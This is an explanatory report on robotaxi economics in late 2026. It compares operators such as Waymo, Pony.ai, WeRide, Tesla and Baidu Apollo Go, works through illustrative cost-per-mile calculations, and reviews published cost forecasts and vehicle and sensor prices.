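# Whether robotaxi services can scale economically

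## What is a robotaxi service?

A robotaxi service carries paying passengers in cars driven by an onboard computer, with no human driver in the car. Riders book through a phone app, much as they would book an Uber. The largest American operator is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In China, the search company Baidu runs a service called Apollo Go. Two younger Chinese firms, Pony.ai and WeRide, run fleets there and abroad.

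Google began work on self-driving cars in 2009 and made the project a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. Waymo started selling rides around Phoenix, Arizona, in December 2018. Some of these rides had safety drivers at first, but in October 2020 Waymo became the first company to offer the general public rides without them. Baidu obtained permits for fully driverless taxis in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, carried passengers in San Francisco until October 2023, when one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. California withdrew Cruise's permission to operate, and Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars. General Motors later stopped funding the service.

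A robotaxi operator saves the driver's pay but takes on the cost of the car, the sensors, the support staff and the hours when nobody wants a ride. Whether the service can scale economically depends on whether the savings exceed these costs, and in how many places.

### Driverless within approved conditions

Robotaxis are driverless only within set limits. They are level 4 on the scale of driving automation from SAE International, a standards body, which runs from 0 to 5. A level 4 system does all the driving within those limits and brings the car to a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong. Most driver-assistance systems in private cars are level 2, which means a person must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. A level 5 car could go anywhere a human driver could, but nobody has built one.

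Those limits, called the operating conditions (engineers say "operational design domain"), are the places, roads, speeds and weather in which a driverless system is approved to drive. A system might be approved for city streets in light rain but not for snow. The service area is the part of a city in which riders can start and end a trip, and its shape matters as well as its size. Pony.ai used to run two separate zones in Guangzhou. According to its third-quarter filing, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), it has since joined them into one zone of more than 1,000 square kilometres. As a result, riders can now take the long trip between the outlying Nansha district and the centre.

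Regulators can also narrow an approval after granting it. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in all its markets, although the order covers only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The service continued on city streets, but long trips became slower.

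During testing, a company may put a safety driver behind the wheel or an employee in the passenger seat who can stop the car. Paying either one for every hour on the road eliminates the saving that the business depends on. Tesla opened its service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. The Austin fleet did not appear to be running without a supervisor on board until August 2026 (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). Pony.ai has followed a similar path in Zagreb, Croatia, where it began carrying riders in April 2026 and in September started a trial for invited passengers with no staff in the car.

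### From booking to drop-off

Riders book a robotaxi through an app, which may belong to a separate ride-hailing company. In Austin and Atlanta, riders book Waymo's cars through Uber, according to Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026). WeRide works with Uber and with Grab, a south-east Asian ride-hailing app, according to *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026), a 凤凰网 news report on WeRide's third quarter.

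The rider enters a destination in the app, which checks that both ends of the trip are inside the service area and quotes a fare. Dispatch software then picks a car, usually one nearby, and the car drives empty to a legal stopping place, which may be around the corner from the rider. The rider unlocks the door with the phone, buckles up and presses a button to start the trip.

The car's computer chooses every movement using data from cameras and, on most makes, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). When it can't find a clear way forward, for example because roadworks have half closed a lane, it sends a request to remote assistance staff, who look at the scene and advise on how to proceed. Waymo's cars in California stopped for this reason 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, about four times for every 100 rides, according to an analysis of state data by Hubbard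 (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

The rider gets out at the destination, and the app charges the fare. The car then goes to another pickup, waits somewhere, or returns to a depot, where people charge it, clean it and look for forgotten phones.

### Three ways to sell a ride

A taxi firm owns cars and either employs drivers or leases the cars to them by the shift. Under a lease, the driver pays a set fee, keeps the fares and bears the risk of a slow night. The firm's cars still lose value every month, but the lease fees help offset that loss.

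A ride-hailing platform such as Uber or Lyft matches riders with drivers, who mostly use their own cars, and takes a share of each fare. When demand drops in mid-afternoon, drivers log off or wait unpaid, so the platform doesn't pay for idle cars or drivers' time. On a Friday night, higher fares bring more drivers onto the platform. Drivers pay for their car loans, insurance and worn tyres whether demand is high or low.

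A robotaxi operator owns or finances its fleet, so it pays for the cars even when demand is low and can't save money by sending drivers home. If it buys enough cars for Friday night, many will stand idle on Tuesday morning, but with fewer cars it would have to turn riders away on Friday. One way around this is to share an app with human drivers, who can cover the peak.

Several companies may split the robotaxi operator's job. *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026* (Monika, 2026) describes a plan to open in Madrid by the end of 2026, with WeRide supplying the driving technology, Uber bringing the riders and a company called AVOMO running the fleet. Abroad, WeRide generally has local partners pay for the cars while it provides the technology and remote support, according to its quarterly filing, *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). In a similar arrangement at Pony.ai, partners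 buy the cars and then pay the company a technology licence fee for as long as the cars run, as 杨 (2026) explained in *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%*. Such deals keep the cost of buying the cars off the technology company's accounts, but the cars are no cheaper to own, and the partner who bought them will want a return.

### Counting the money

A few terms make the comparison exact, and one imaginary car can serve for all the examples. Say it gives 16 rides a day, each five miles long, at $15 a ride. That makes $240 in fares. (These are round numbers for easy arithmetic, not estimates of what any real car earns.)

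A fixed cost does not fall when the car drives less. Depreciation, finance and insurance on this car come to $110 a day, even on days when it never leaves the depot. A variable cost depends on how far the car drives. At 50 cents a mile for electricity, tyres and cleaning, driving 160 miles in a day costs $80, and driving 80 miles costs $40.

A paid mile is a mile with a paying passenger aboard, and an empty mile is any other, including the drive to a pickup. Our car's 16 rides cover 80 paid miles, so the other 80 miles of its 160-mile day are empty. This is close to Waymo's actual split in California in the third quarter of 2026, when 47.9% of its miles had no rider aboard, by Hubbard's figures. The average ride there covered 4.25 miles, and the fleet drove about 3.9 empty miles per ride.

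Utilisation is the share of a car's available hours that it spends carrying passengers. If the imaginary car is available for 20 hours and carries passengers for five of them, its utilisation is 25%.

Contribution per car is a car's yearly revenue minus the costs that exist only because that car is in service. In our example, $240 in daily revenue minus costs of $80 and $110 leaves $50 a day, or $18,250 a year if every day is the same. Unit economics is the broader term for this kind of calculation, which counts revenue and cost per car, per ride or per mile and excludes central costs such as research. Per ride, our car brings in $15 and costs just under $12.

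Such figures can mislead by mixing different kinds of mile or by leaving out costs. The car's $190 of daily cost is $1.19 for each mile it drives and $2.38 for each paid mile, so confusing the two can make a cost look half as large as it is. Pony.ai's cars have reached positive unit economics in Guangzhou and then in Shenzhen, but the calculation excludes head-office research, the start-up costs of new cities and expansion abroad, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026).

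A slow day hurts a robotaxi operator more than it hurts a platform, because the operator has to pay for its cars even when they sit idle. If demand for the same car halves, fares fall to $120 and the variable cost to $40, but the fixed cost stays at $110, so a $50 surplus becomes a $30 loss. A platform that takes a quarter of each fare and owns no cars would still collect $30, down from $60.

### The operators in late 2026

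Robotaxi companies report their size in different units, which makes them hard to rank. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) takes its figure from Robotaxi Tracker, a website that relies on crowdsourced and public data. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) measures Baidu's Apollo Go service in kilometres, and its count of 30 cities includes places such as London and Hong Kong, where Baidu is still testing.

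| Operator | Robotaxis | Where | Latest measure of use | Anyone on board? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 4,000 (October; DiMauro) | 15 US metro areas (November; Potter) | About 357,000 rides a week in California alone (September; Hubbard) | No |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 (30 September; Pony AI) | Chinese cities including Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Shanghai; Zagreb | Third-quarter fare income up nearly 400% in a year | No in its driverless commercial service; in Zagreb, driverless for invited riders |
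| WeRide | Over 2,300 (31 October; WeRide) | Guangzhou, Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Singapore, canton of Zurich (凤凰网) | 21 rides per car per day in Guangzhou (third quarter) | Varies by city |
| Tesla | Over 1,300 (early December; Kothari) | Mostly Texas and Florida | 10 million autonomous miles to date | Varies; apparently no one in Austin (Bonk) |
| Baidu Apollo Go | — | 30 cities, some for testing only (October; 杨) | 34 million autonomous km in the third quarter | No in driverless services such as Dubai and Shenzhen |

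Zoox, which Amazon owns, also runs a robotaxi service, though it is at an earlier stage. It builds its own vehicle, which has no steering wheel or pedals. It first carried passengers in Foster City, California, in February 2023 and opened free rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025.

The four fleets with a vehicle count total roughly 10,400 cars, fewer than the 13,600 or so yellow taxis licensed in New York City alone. The industry is still small, and its mileage is unevenly spread. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, against about 21 million for Apollo Go everywhere. Tesla's 10 million miles are a running total, and the company has not explained how many were driven with a supervisor in the car. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that Tesla had announced only one million miles without a supervisor by early September.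 Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week in October, but Waymo was still covering about seven times Tesla's weekly distance nationwide, according to Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*.

The gap between operators may be smaller when measured in daily rides per car. Bloomberg estimates cited by Herger put more than 1,200 Waymo cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles around the start of September. At that fleet size, California's roughly 51,000 rides a day that month would average at most about 24 per car, not far from WeRide's 21 in Guangzhou, where fares and wages are very different.

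Waymo can open in a new city with a few dozen cars. By the same estimates, Dallas had about 100 of its cars, and San Antonio and Denver had dozens each. San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix together had more than 2,600, so most of Waymo's evidence on whether a large fleet can stay busy comes from those three cities.

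## What does a driverless mile cost?

The cost of carrying a passenger one mile in a robotaxi depends on four quantities:

> cost per paid mile = (yearly fixed cost ÷ yearly miles + running cost per mile) ÷ (1 − share of empty miles)

A robotaxi's yearly fixed costs are mainly depreciation, interest, insurance and parking, and the fixed cost per mile falls as the car drives more. Variable costs include electricity, tyres, cleaning, repairs and support staff's time. Adding the fixed and variable costs per mile gives the cost per mile driven. The cost per paid mile is the total cost divided by the number of paid miles, so if half the miles are empty, it is twice the cost per mile driven.

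The base case is an illustrative car that costs $100,000, including its sensors and computer. The operator writes it off over five years at 8% interest. Equal yearly payments on those terms come to $100,000 × 0.08 ÷ (1 − 1.08⁻⁵), or about $25,000. Insurance and parking add $10,000 a year. The car drives 50,000 miles a year, costs 50 cents a mile to run and has no passenger for 41.1% of its miles.

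- Fixed cost per mile: ($25,000 + $10,000) ÷ 50,000 = $0.70
- Cost per mile driven: $0.70 + $0.50 = $1.20
- Cost per paid mile: $1.20 ÷ (1 − 0.411) = about $2.04

This car drives about 81 paid miles a day. At 4.25 miles a ride, Waymo's recent average in California, it would provide 19 rides a day at a cost of $8.66 each. FutureSearch's *Waymo Profitability Forecast* (2026) assumes a similar number for Waymo's cars, about 20 trips a day. Waymo's higher share of empty miles in California, 47.9%, would raise the base-case cost to $2.30 per paid mile. Driving only 30,000 miles a year, with the same share of them empty, would raise it more, to $2.83.

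The $2.04 covers the car and its upkeep. It excludes research, launching in new cities, head office costs, any commission paid to a booking app, and profit.

### What removing the driver saves

For most riders, the alternative to a robotaxi is an Uber or a Lyft. In the second quarter of 2026, the average ride cost the customer $24.62 on Uber and $19.83 on Lyft, according to Gridwise's *Premium rides are boosting Uber and Lyft*, which draws on drivers' trip records. Uber kept a $5.30 platform fee and Lyft kept $3.11. Drivers grossed an average of $15.78 per trip, or $24.41 per working hour.

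Driver pay therefore comes to about 64% of the average Uber price, and the platform fee to about 22%. The remaining $3.54 presumably goes mostly to insurance, taxes and local charges. The split is rough, because the $15.78 is an average for all ride-hailing drivers and not only Uber's. (The same subtraction for Lyft leaves just 94 cents.)

A robotaxi operator can't save the whole $15.78, because drivers use part of it to pay for their cars, and the operator also needs a car, which is more expensive. *Integrated Multi-Modal Transit Network Design via Dynamic Line Generation* (2026), a study of how cities might combine buses with on-demand cars, puts the cost of owning and running a new car at 82 cents a mile and the driver's wage at $1.39 a mile.

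If the average trip is five miles long and the human driver has the same share of empty miles as the base case, each ride takes about 8.5 miles of driving.

| Cost of a five-mile ride | Human driver | Base-case robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Car and its upkeep | $6.96 | $10.19 |
| Driver's time | $8.82 | — |
| Total | $15.78 | $10.19 |

Removing the driver saves $8.82, or 36% of the average Uber price. The robotaxi's higher costs offset $3.23 of this, leaving a net saving of $5.59, or 23% of the price. Some of the $3.54 might also be saved, since the base case already includes insurance. The platform fee mostly remains, because somebody still has to run the app, take payments and handle complaints.

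The split between car and driver is uncertain. On these numbers, a driver who gives about one and a half rides an hour keeps about $13.60 an hour after paying for the car. Drivers with older, cheaper cars keep more, so more of the $15.78 pays for their time. At the transit study's wage of $1.39 a mile, the driver's time on the same trip would be worth $11.80, or 48% of the price.

Trip length matters more, because the $15.78 is an average over trips of all lengths, while the robotaxi's cost grows with every mile. If the average trip in Gridwise's data were longer than about 7.7 miles, the base-case robotaxi would cost more than the driver and the driver's car together. The real threshold is probably somewhat higher, since long trips usually involve fewer empty miles per paid mile.

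Gross driver pay per trip also rose 7.6% in a year and passed its 2021 peak, which makes a driverless car more attractive even if its own cost stays the same. But premium rides have pushed up the average fare. They made up 20.1% of Uber trips in the second quarter, up from 14.0% two years earlier, and the median Uber ride cost only $18.01. A robotaxi that competes for ordinary trips must therefore cover its costs with less than the average fare of $24.62.

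### Current estimates

Published estimates of what a robotaxi costs today range from under $1 to about $16 a mile. Estimates for the mid-2030s are much closer together, mostly between 60 cents and $1.30.

In *Here at Last*, written for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger and colleagues (2026) put the initial cost of a service at $5 to $10 per kilometre, or $8 to $16 a mile. They expect larger fleets and better technology to bring this down to 80 cents per kilometre in the United States by 2035, and think it could fall to the equivalent of 40 cents in China, where technology and service staff are cheaper. An operator would need 15,000 to 20,000 cars, probably spread over 10 to 15 cities, to break even on operations, and costs could reach the break-even point in about seven years. Waymo already operates in 15 metro areas, but its 4,000 or so cars are about a quarter of the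 fleet needed.

The cost of opening a city helps explain why fleet size matters so much. Hagenmaier and colleagues estimate that starting commercial service in a new American city takes up to two years and $15 million to $30 million, mostly for software, connectivity and mapping. If an operator spends $20 million and spreads it over five years, ignoring interest, the launch adds 27 cents to the cost of each mile for a fleet of 300 base-case cars, but 7 cents for a fleet of 1,200, roughly what Waymo has in San Francisco. BCG says operators typically add only 250 to 300 cars a year in a city, so the cost per mile can stay high for several years.

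McKinsey's *Getting on board with shared autonomous mobility* estimates a cost of $8.20 per mile driven for an American city with 1,000 robotaxis, counting the car, the city operation and the global business. At large scale, the cost could fall to about $1.30 by 2035. The estimate dates from 2024, according to McKinsey's *What is a self-driving car*.

Banks estimate a much lower cost. Molla's *Where Morgan Stanley thinks autonomous taxis will be in 2032* reports the bank's estimate that Waymo now spends $1.43 a mile and will spend 99 cents by 2028. FutureSearch notes that Morgan Stanley puts Tesla's cost at 81 cents, although Tesla has far less experience running a large driverless fleet. Morgan Stanley's *Robotaxis Enter the Fast Lane* (2026) forecasts that running costs across the industry will fall by about 20% over three years, and that companies will make a profit of roughly 10% on each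 ride by 2028.

Goldman Sachs expects the American cost to drop below $1 a mile by 2035 for a company that both builds and operates its cars, partly because it expects depreciation to fall from about 35 cents a mile in 2025 to 14 cents in 2035. At the base case's mileage and five-year life, those figures correspond to cars costing $87,500 and $35,000. Changing only the car's price to $35,000 lowers the base case's cost from $1.20 to 88 cents per mile driven, and from $2.04 to $1.49 per paid mile. Goldman's forecast is therefore arithmetically plausible if cars become that cheap and still last five years. The forecast also assumes cheaper insurance and fewer paid hours of remote staff per mile.

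German figures are less encouraging. P3 Group's *Producing the Autonomous Vehicle Kilometer* estimates the total cost of ownership under German rules, which require trained staff to supervise the cars from a control centre. A pilot costs about €3.80 per kilometre driven and an early commercial service €2.50. At scale, the cost would fall to €1.40, about the same as a conventional German taxi at €1.40 to €1.50, because spending on software, vehicles and supervision would offset nearly all the savings on drivers' wages. P3 expects the cost to fall further, to €1.16 within five years, through cheaper software licences and vehicles, more automated depots and busier cars.

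The table converts all of these to miles and leaves the German figures in euros.

| Estimate | Early or current cost per mile | Later cost per mile | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagenmaier and colleagues | $8–16 | $1.29 in the US by 2035; $0.64 in China | Much larger fleets, cheaper technology |
| McKinsey | $8.20 | $1.30 by 2035 | 1,000 cars in one US city at first; includes city and global costs |
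| Molla, on Morgan Stanley | $1.43 (Waymo) | $0.99 by 2028 | Growth in scale and better technology |
| Goldman Sachs | — | Under $1 in the US by 2035 | Operator builds its own cars; depreciation falls to $0.14 |
| P3 Group | €6.11 in a pilot; €4.02 in early service | €2.25 at scale; €1.87 within five years | German supervision rules |

The later figures are forecasts by firms that sell advice or research to companies and investors in the industry. These firms agree on roughly $1 to $1.30 a mile for America, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They all assume that fleets will grow large and hardware will get cheap, and no operator has yet shown what it costs to run 20,000 cars.

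### How older forecasts have fared

Cost forecasts were much lower before anyone ran a large fleet. In 2019 General Motors, which then owned Cruise, put ride-hailing at about $3 a mile, most of it for the driver, and expected driverless rides to cost about $1 a mile, according to Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (2019). A 2013 academic study of shared driverless cars gave a still lower estimate of 41 cents a mile, falling to 15 cents in purpose-built vehicles.

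In *Cost-based analysis of autonomous mobility services* (2018), Bösch, Becker and colleagues, transport researchers at ETH Zurich, built up the cost of each kind of transport from its parts. They started with the yearly and per-kilometre costs of an ordinary car and adjusted each item for electric drive, automation and fleet ownership. They then added wages, interest rates and cleaning prices. To convert the total into a cost per passenger-kilometre (one passenger carried one kilometre), they assumed an average speed, trip length and number of passengers.

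*Impact of vehicle automation and electric propulsion on production costs* (Becker, Becker and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to 17 cities. Automation and electric drive together cut the cost of a Zurich taxi by 85%, from $2.76 to 41 cents per passenger-kilometre. The cost fell from 93 to 22 cents in San Francisco, from 33 to 10 cents in Beijing and from 9 to 6 cents in Delhi. Wages explain most of the difference between cities. The driver accounted for 87% of a conventional taxi's cost in Zurich but only 43% in Jakarta. Electric drive alone made little difference.

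Several inputs look optimistic now:

- **Sensors and computer:** they assumed an extra $5,000 per car, a future mass-market price. Waymo's Jaguar cars cost $150,000 to $200,000 fully equipped, according to FutureSearch, though newer models should be cheaper.
- **Overhead:** they assumed that a driverless fleet would cost no more to manage than a conventional one, because the company would no longer have drivers to manage. In P3 Group's figures, remote supervision is one of the main costs.
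- **Depreciation:** in San Francisco it came to 2.6 cents per passenger-kilometre. With 1.5 passengers on an average ride, as the study assumed, that is about 6 cents per occupied mile. Goldman's figure for 2025 is 35 cents a mile.

Their attention to cleaning has held up better. A driverless car has no driver to tidy it between fares, so it has to go to a depot, and passengers may be messier when nobody is watching. Becker and colleagues assumed one clean every 40 rides, which at $15 a clean in Austin comes to 38 cents a ride. Austin's taxi trips were short, at 3.7 kilometres, so cleaning was the largest single cost, at 10 of the 39 cents per passenger-kilometre. In the working-paper version of the earlier study, Bösch, Becker and colleagues (2017) had already concluded that cleaning could make shared fleets less efficient than people expected, and that many households would keep their own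 cars.

The prediction that rich cities would gain most has only partly held. Becker and colleagues thought that in poorer countries the savings might be too small to make up for losing a human driver's help. BCG also expects robotaxis to concentrate in high-wage cities. Yet Chinese operators have deployed thousands of cars, even though the Becker study put the saving in Beijing at 23 cents per passenger-kilometre, a tenth of Zurich's. Cheaper cars partly explain this. Becker and colleagues also used income data from 2013 and warned that Chinese incomes had probably risen since.

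Later work from Zurich estimated higher fares by taking riders' behaviour into account. EE World's *Driverless vehicles may lead to traffic congestion in cities* describes how ETH researchers asked 359 people in the canton what fares and waiting times would persuade them to switch, then simulated the city's traffic. A small fleet meant long waits and few customers, while a large one meant idle cars and high fares. The best balance was about 3,000 taxis at 0.56 Swiss francs per kilometre, compared with 2.73 francs for a conventional taxi. Another simulation, *Simulation of price, customer behaviour and system impact*, found that a service covering its costs could charge 0.75 francs with average waits of about four minutes. Both fares are far below a human-driven taxi's, but the gap narrows when the fleet has to keep enough cars waiting near its riders.

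### A more pessimistic forecast

In *Autonomous taxis & public health*, Nunes and Hernandez (2020) used the actual costs of taxi firms and car owners in San Francisco to examine whether a robotaxi could compete with owning a car. They found that to match the cost of a private car, a robotaxi carrying one party at a time would have to raise its utilisation from 52% to 100% and cut its profit from 27 to 17 cents a mile. No taxi can carry passengers all the time, so in practice a robotaxi could not match that cost without shared rides. Even with sharing, the average number of people aboard would have to rise from 1.67 to 2.2.

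*MIT Paper Tackles The Challenging Economics Of Autonomous Taxis* (Niedermeyer, 2019) gives the inputs to an earlier version of Nunes and Hernandez's analysis. They estimated that a private car cost 72 cents a mile and a robotaxi between $1.58 and $6.01. For the robotaxi, they assumed a $250,000 taxi medallion (a city licence that owners can trade), $9,600 a year for insurance and $211,662 a year for remote safety oversight. They also assumed that the car itself cost only $15,000, which they admitted was unrealistically low.

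Two of these inputs were wrong. They included the cost of a medallion, which Waymo has not had to buy because it operates in San Francisco under state permits, and they understated the price of each car by at least a factor of ten. Oversight would add $4.23 per mile if a single base-case car bore the full cost, but about 8 cents if 50 cars shared it.

The assumption about utilisation has held up surprisingly well. In the third quarter of 2026, 52.1% of Waymo's miles in California had a rider aboard, so even with the driver removed, nearly half the miles had no rider. The match is partly luck, because Waymo's figure is a share of miles, whereas Axios describes the taxi figure as a share of time.

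The conclusion also still holds, since the base case costs $2.04 per paid mile, more than twice the 82 cents it costs to run a new private car. But a robotaxi company can succeed without being cheaper than car ownership, as taxi firms always have. It needs to beat Uber and Lyft on price, and their customers pay for a driver as well as a car. The cost of car ownership matters for the larger forecasts, in which robotaxis replace much of the driving people now do themselves.

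### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from units. The base-case car costs $1.20 per mile driven (75 cents per kilometre) and $2.04 per paid mile ($1.27 per kilometre). With an average of 1.5 passengers per ride, it costs $1.36 per passenger-mile (84 cents per passenger-kilometre). BCG's American figure for 2035 is 80 cents per kilometre. Hagenmaier and colleagues expect fares to fall to the same level, so they probably mean a paid kilometre. The base-case cost per paid kilometre would have to fall by 37% to reach their target, even though the car already costs less than 80 cents per kilometre driven.

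The cost per kilometre also depends on demand. For Austin, Becker and colleagues estimated 39 cents per kilometre, while an earlier study had found 26 cents. They attributed most of the difference to the earlier study leaving out substantial cleaning costs and assuming that all of the city's travel would move to robotaxis, which would keep the cars busy and close to their next riders. Becker and colleagues instead used the trips that taxis and Ubers actually make.

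The widest gap, between Morgan Stanley's $1.43 and the $8 or more from McKinsey and BCG, is too large for differences in units or demand to explain. The most likely reason is that the higher estimates include more of the company's costs. McKinsey explicitly counts city and global costs, which hardly change when an operator adds a car. For example, if an operator spends $1 billion a year on engineering, mapping and head office, and has 4,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year, that spending adds $5 a mile. The base case then rises from $1.20 to $6.20. With 20,000 cars, the same spending adds $1 a mile.

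## What do the vehicle, sensors and computer cost?

In the base case, each mile driven costs $1.20, of which 50 cents goes to paying off the $100,000 car. A cheaper car is an obvious way to make rides cheaper, and Waymo, Pony.ai, Baidu and Tesla have all introduced one. No American operator publishes the price of a finished robotaxi, so the figures for Waymo come from customs records, company remarks and analysts' guesses, and the highest is about twice the lowest.

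### What the hardware does

Cameras capture colour and fine detail, so only they can tell a red light from a green one. They depend on outside light and work less well in darkness and glare. Lidar emits its own light and times the return of each pulse to measure the shape and distance of objects by day or night. Radar works similarly with radio waves. It produces a coarser picture, but it measures speed directly and works through fog and dust. Waymo (2026) also fits microphones, which can often pick up a siren before the ambulance comes into view.

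Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, according to Waymo (2024). The previous generation, on the company's Jaguar cars, has 29 cameras, 5 lidars and 6 radars, according to 9to5Google. The new system cuts the total from 40 sensors to 23, almost entirely by removing cameras. The new cameras are sharper, at 17 megapixels, so fewer can cover the same view.

The onboard computer combines all this into one picture of the surroundings and plans a path through it within milliseconds. That is too fast to wait for a distant server to reply, so the car has to carry all the computing power it needs. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a computer with two halves that normally share the work. If one fails, the other takes over. A custom chip handles the raw sensor data, and the car's liquid cooling keeps the system running through Phoenix summers and Midwestern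 winters.

In a car with ordinary driver assistance, the driver is the backup. A robotaxi has no driver, so it needs a second way to steer, brake and see. Automotive Dive lists backup steering and braking among the sixth-generation system's features, and overlapping sensors also provide backup. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) describes a case shown by Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, in which a car caught a tree branch that its wipers couldn't remove and used its other sensors to drive back to the depot.

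Waymo doesn't publish a price for each part, but it says that its new cameras cost about the same as ordinary automotive ones, and that lidar and radar have become cheaper as carmakers fit them to consumer cars. The only figure for the whole kit comes from New Mobility News' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026), which attributes to Waymo a cost of under $20,000 per car, less than half that of the previous kit. If the old kit cost $40,000 and the new one costs $20,000, the average per sensor fell from $1,000 to about $870. Waymo seems to have saved more by removing sensors than by paying less for each one, though the kit price presumably includes the computer.

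### What Waymo pays for a car

Most of Waymo's robotaxis are converted Jaguar I-Paces, a luxury electric car. According to The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*, the base car costs about $75,000 and the finished robotaxi $150,000 to $200,000. The I-Pace's replacement, the Ojai, is a four-seat electric van that Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely, makes for robotaxi service. Zeekr builds the van in Ningbo and ships it without Chinese sensors or communications equipment. Waymo and its supplier Magna then fit the driving system in Mesa, Arizona, according to 凤凰网's *美国人可以坐上中国电动车了！极氪制造 还是无人驾驶* (2026).

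Published cost estimates for a finished Ojai differ mainly in how they calculate the tariff. Carscoops, reporting on customs declarations that Forbes obtained, applies a 127.5% tariff to the van's declared value. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs* (2026) uses 102.5%. The Next Web says the duty applies only to a stripped-down value of $10,000 to $20,000. The totals in the first three rows below are sums of the parts.

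| Estimate | Van | Tariff | Sensors and computer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carscoops | $38,000 | $48,450 | $25,000 | About $111,000 |
| CleanTechnica | $38,500 | $39,500 | $25,000 | About $103,000 |
| The Next Web | $38,000 | $10,000–20,000 | Under $20,000 | Up to $78,000 |
| Morgan Stanley, in The Next Web | — | — | — | $125,000 |
| Electrek | — | — | — | About $60,000, "close" but not yet reached |

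The declared value of $38,000 is the most reliable figure because it comes from customs filings. It makes The Next Web's lower taxable value doubtful. Electrek's $60,000 is a rumour. It nearly equals the cost of the van plus a $20,000 kit before any tariff, so it may exclude the tariff.

Even the higher sums may be too low. A $75,000 Jaguar and a $40,000 kit add up to $115,000, but estimates for the finished car range from $150,000 to $200,000. Installation, testing and small production runs presumably account for much of the difference, and CleanTechnica notes that its figure for the Ojai leaves out installation. Morgan Stanley's $125,000 would allow about $14,000 for such costs on top of Carscoops' figure for the parts.

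FutureSearch is more optimistic. It cites a calculation in which a $125,000 robotaxi giving 30 rides a day pays for itself in a year, and concludes that an Ojai based on a $32,000 van would do so in three or four months. But the $32,000 covers only the van, not the driving system or import duty. At $111,000 and the same number of rides, payback would take almost 11 months.

At base-case mileage, a $111,000 Ojai costs $2.14 per paid mile and a $200,000 Jaguar $2.89. Waymo has yet to achieve most of that saving. It had about 3,700 Jaguars in August 2026 but only about 300 Ojais in commercial service, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets*. More than 3,200 Ojais had arrived in the country by then. At the base case's 8% interest rate, an idle van with its duty paid costs about $580 a month in interest.

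### Other ways to build one

Pony.ai cut the parts cost of its seventh-generation driving kit by 70% from the previous version, 虎嗅网 reports. It switched to automotive-grade components and a design that fits several car models, and its partners GAC and BAIC install the kit in the factory instead of converting finished cars. The 70% applies only to the kit, so the price of the complete car will have fallen by less.

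When Baidu unveiled the RT6 in 2022, it put the price of the whole car at 250,000 yuan, then about $37,000. It later lowered this to just over 200,000 yuan, or about $28,000. The RT6 carries lidar as well as cameras, so lidar alone can't explain why American robotaxis cost so much. A Chinese operator starts from a cheap Chinese electric car and pays no American tariff on it.

Tesla relies on cameras. Its Model Y, which it already mass-produces for private buyers, has eight. Its newer Cybercab has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. Elon Musk, the chief executive, has promised a price below $30,000, which is a target and not an audited cost. Tesla reports in a filing that it has installed capacity for more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, but cautions that capacity differs from actual production. By early December, Texas had registered 1,224 Cybercabs and 734 Model Ys for driverless operation.

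| Robotaxi | Sensors | Vehicle | Price disclosed by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Jaguar | 29 cameras, 5 lidars, 6 radars | Converted luxury car | None |
| Waymo Ojai | 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars | Purpose-built van, removable steering wheel | Kit under $20,000 |
| Pony.ai seventh generation | Cameras, lidar, radar | Partners' production cars | Kit parts 70% cheaper than before |
| Baidu RT6 | Cameras, lidar, radar | Purpose-built car | About $28,000 |
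| Tesla Model Y | 8 cameras | Ordinary production car | Sold to the public |
| Tesla Cybercab | Cameras only | Two seats, no steering wheel | Target below $30,000 |
| Zoox | Cameras, lidar, radar | Purpose-built pod, no steering wheel | None |

Zoox has taken the most expensive route by designing its own vehicle from scratch. The Next Web counted roughly 50 of them in service in San Francisco and Las Vegas. Development costs per vehicle are enormous for a fleet that small, but would hardly matter if a carmaker built 100,000. A purpose-built car can still pay off later if it is easier to clean or repair, or if riders prefer it.

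### What a cheaper car saves

If the base-case car cost $50,000 instead of $100,000 and nothing else changed, the yearly payment would drop from about $25,000 to $12,500.

- Fixed cost per mile: ($12,500 + $10,000) ÷ 50,000 = $0.45
- Cost per mile driven: $0.45 + $0.50 = $0.95
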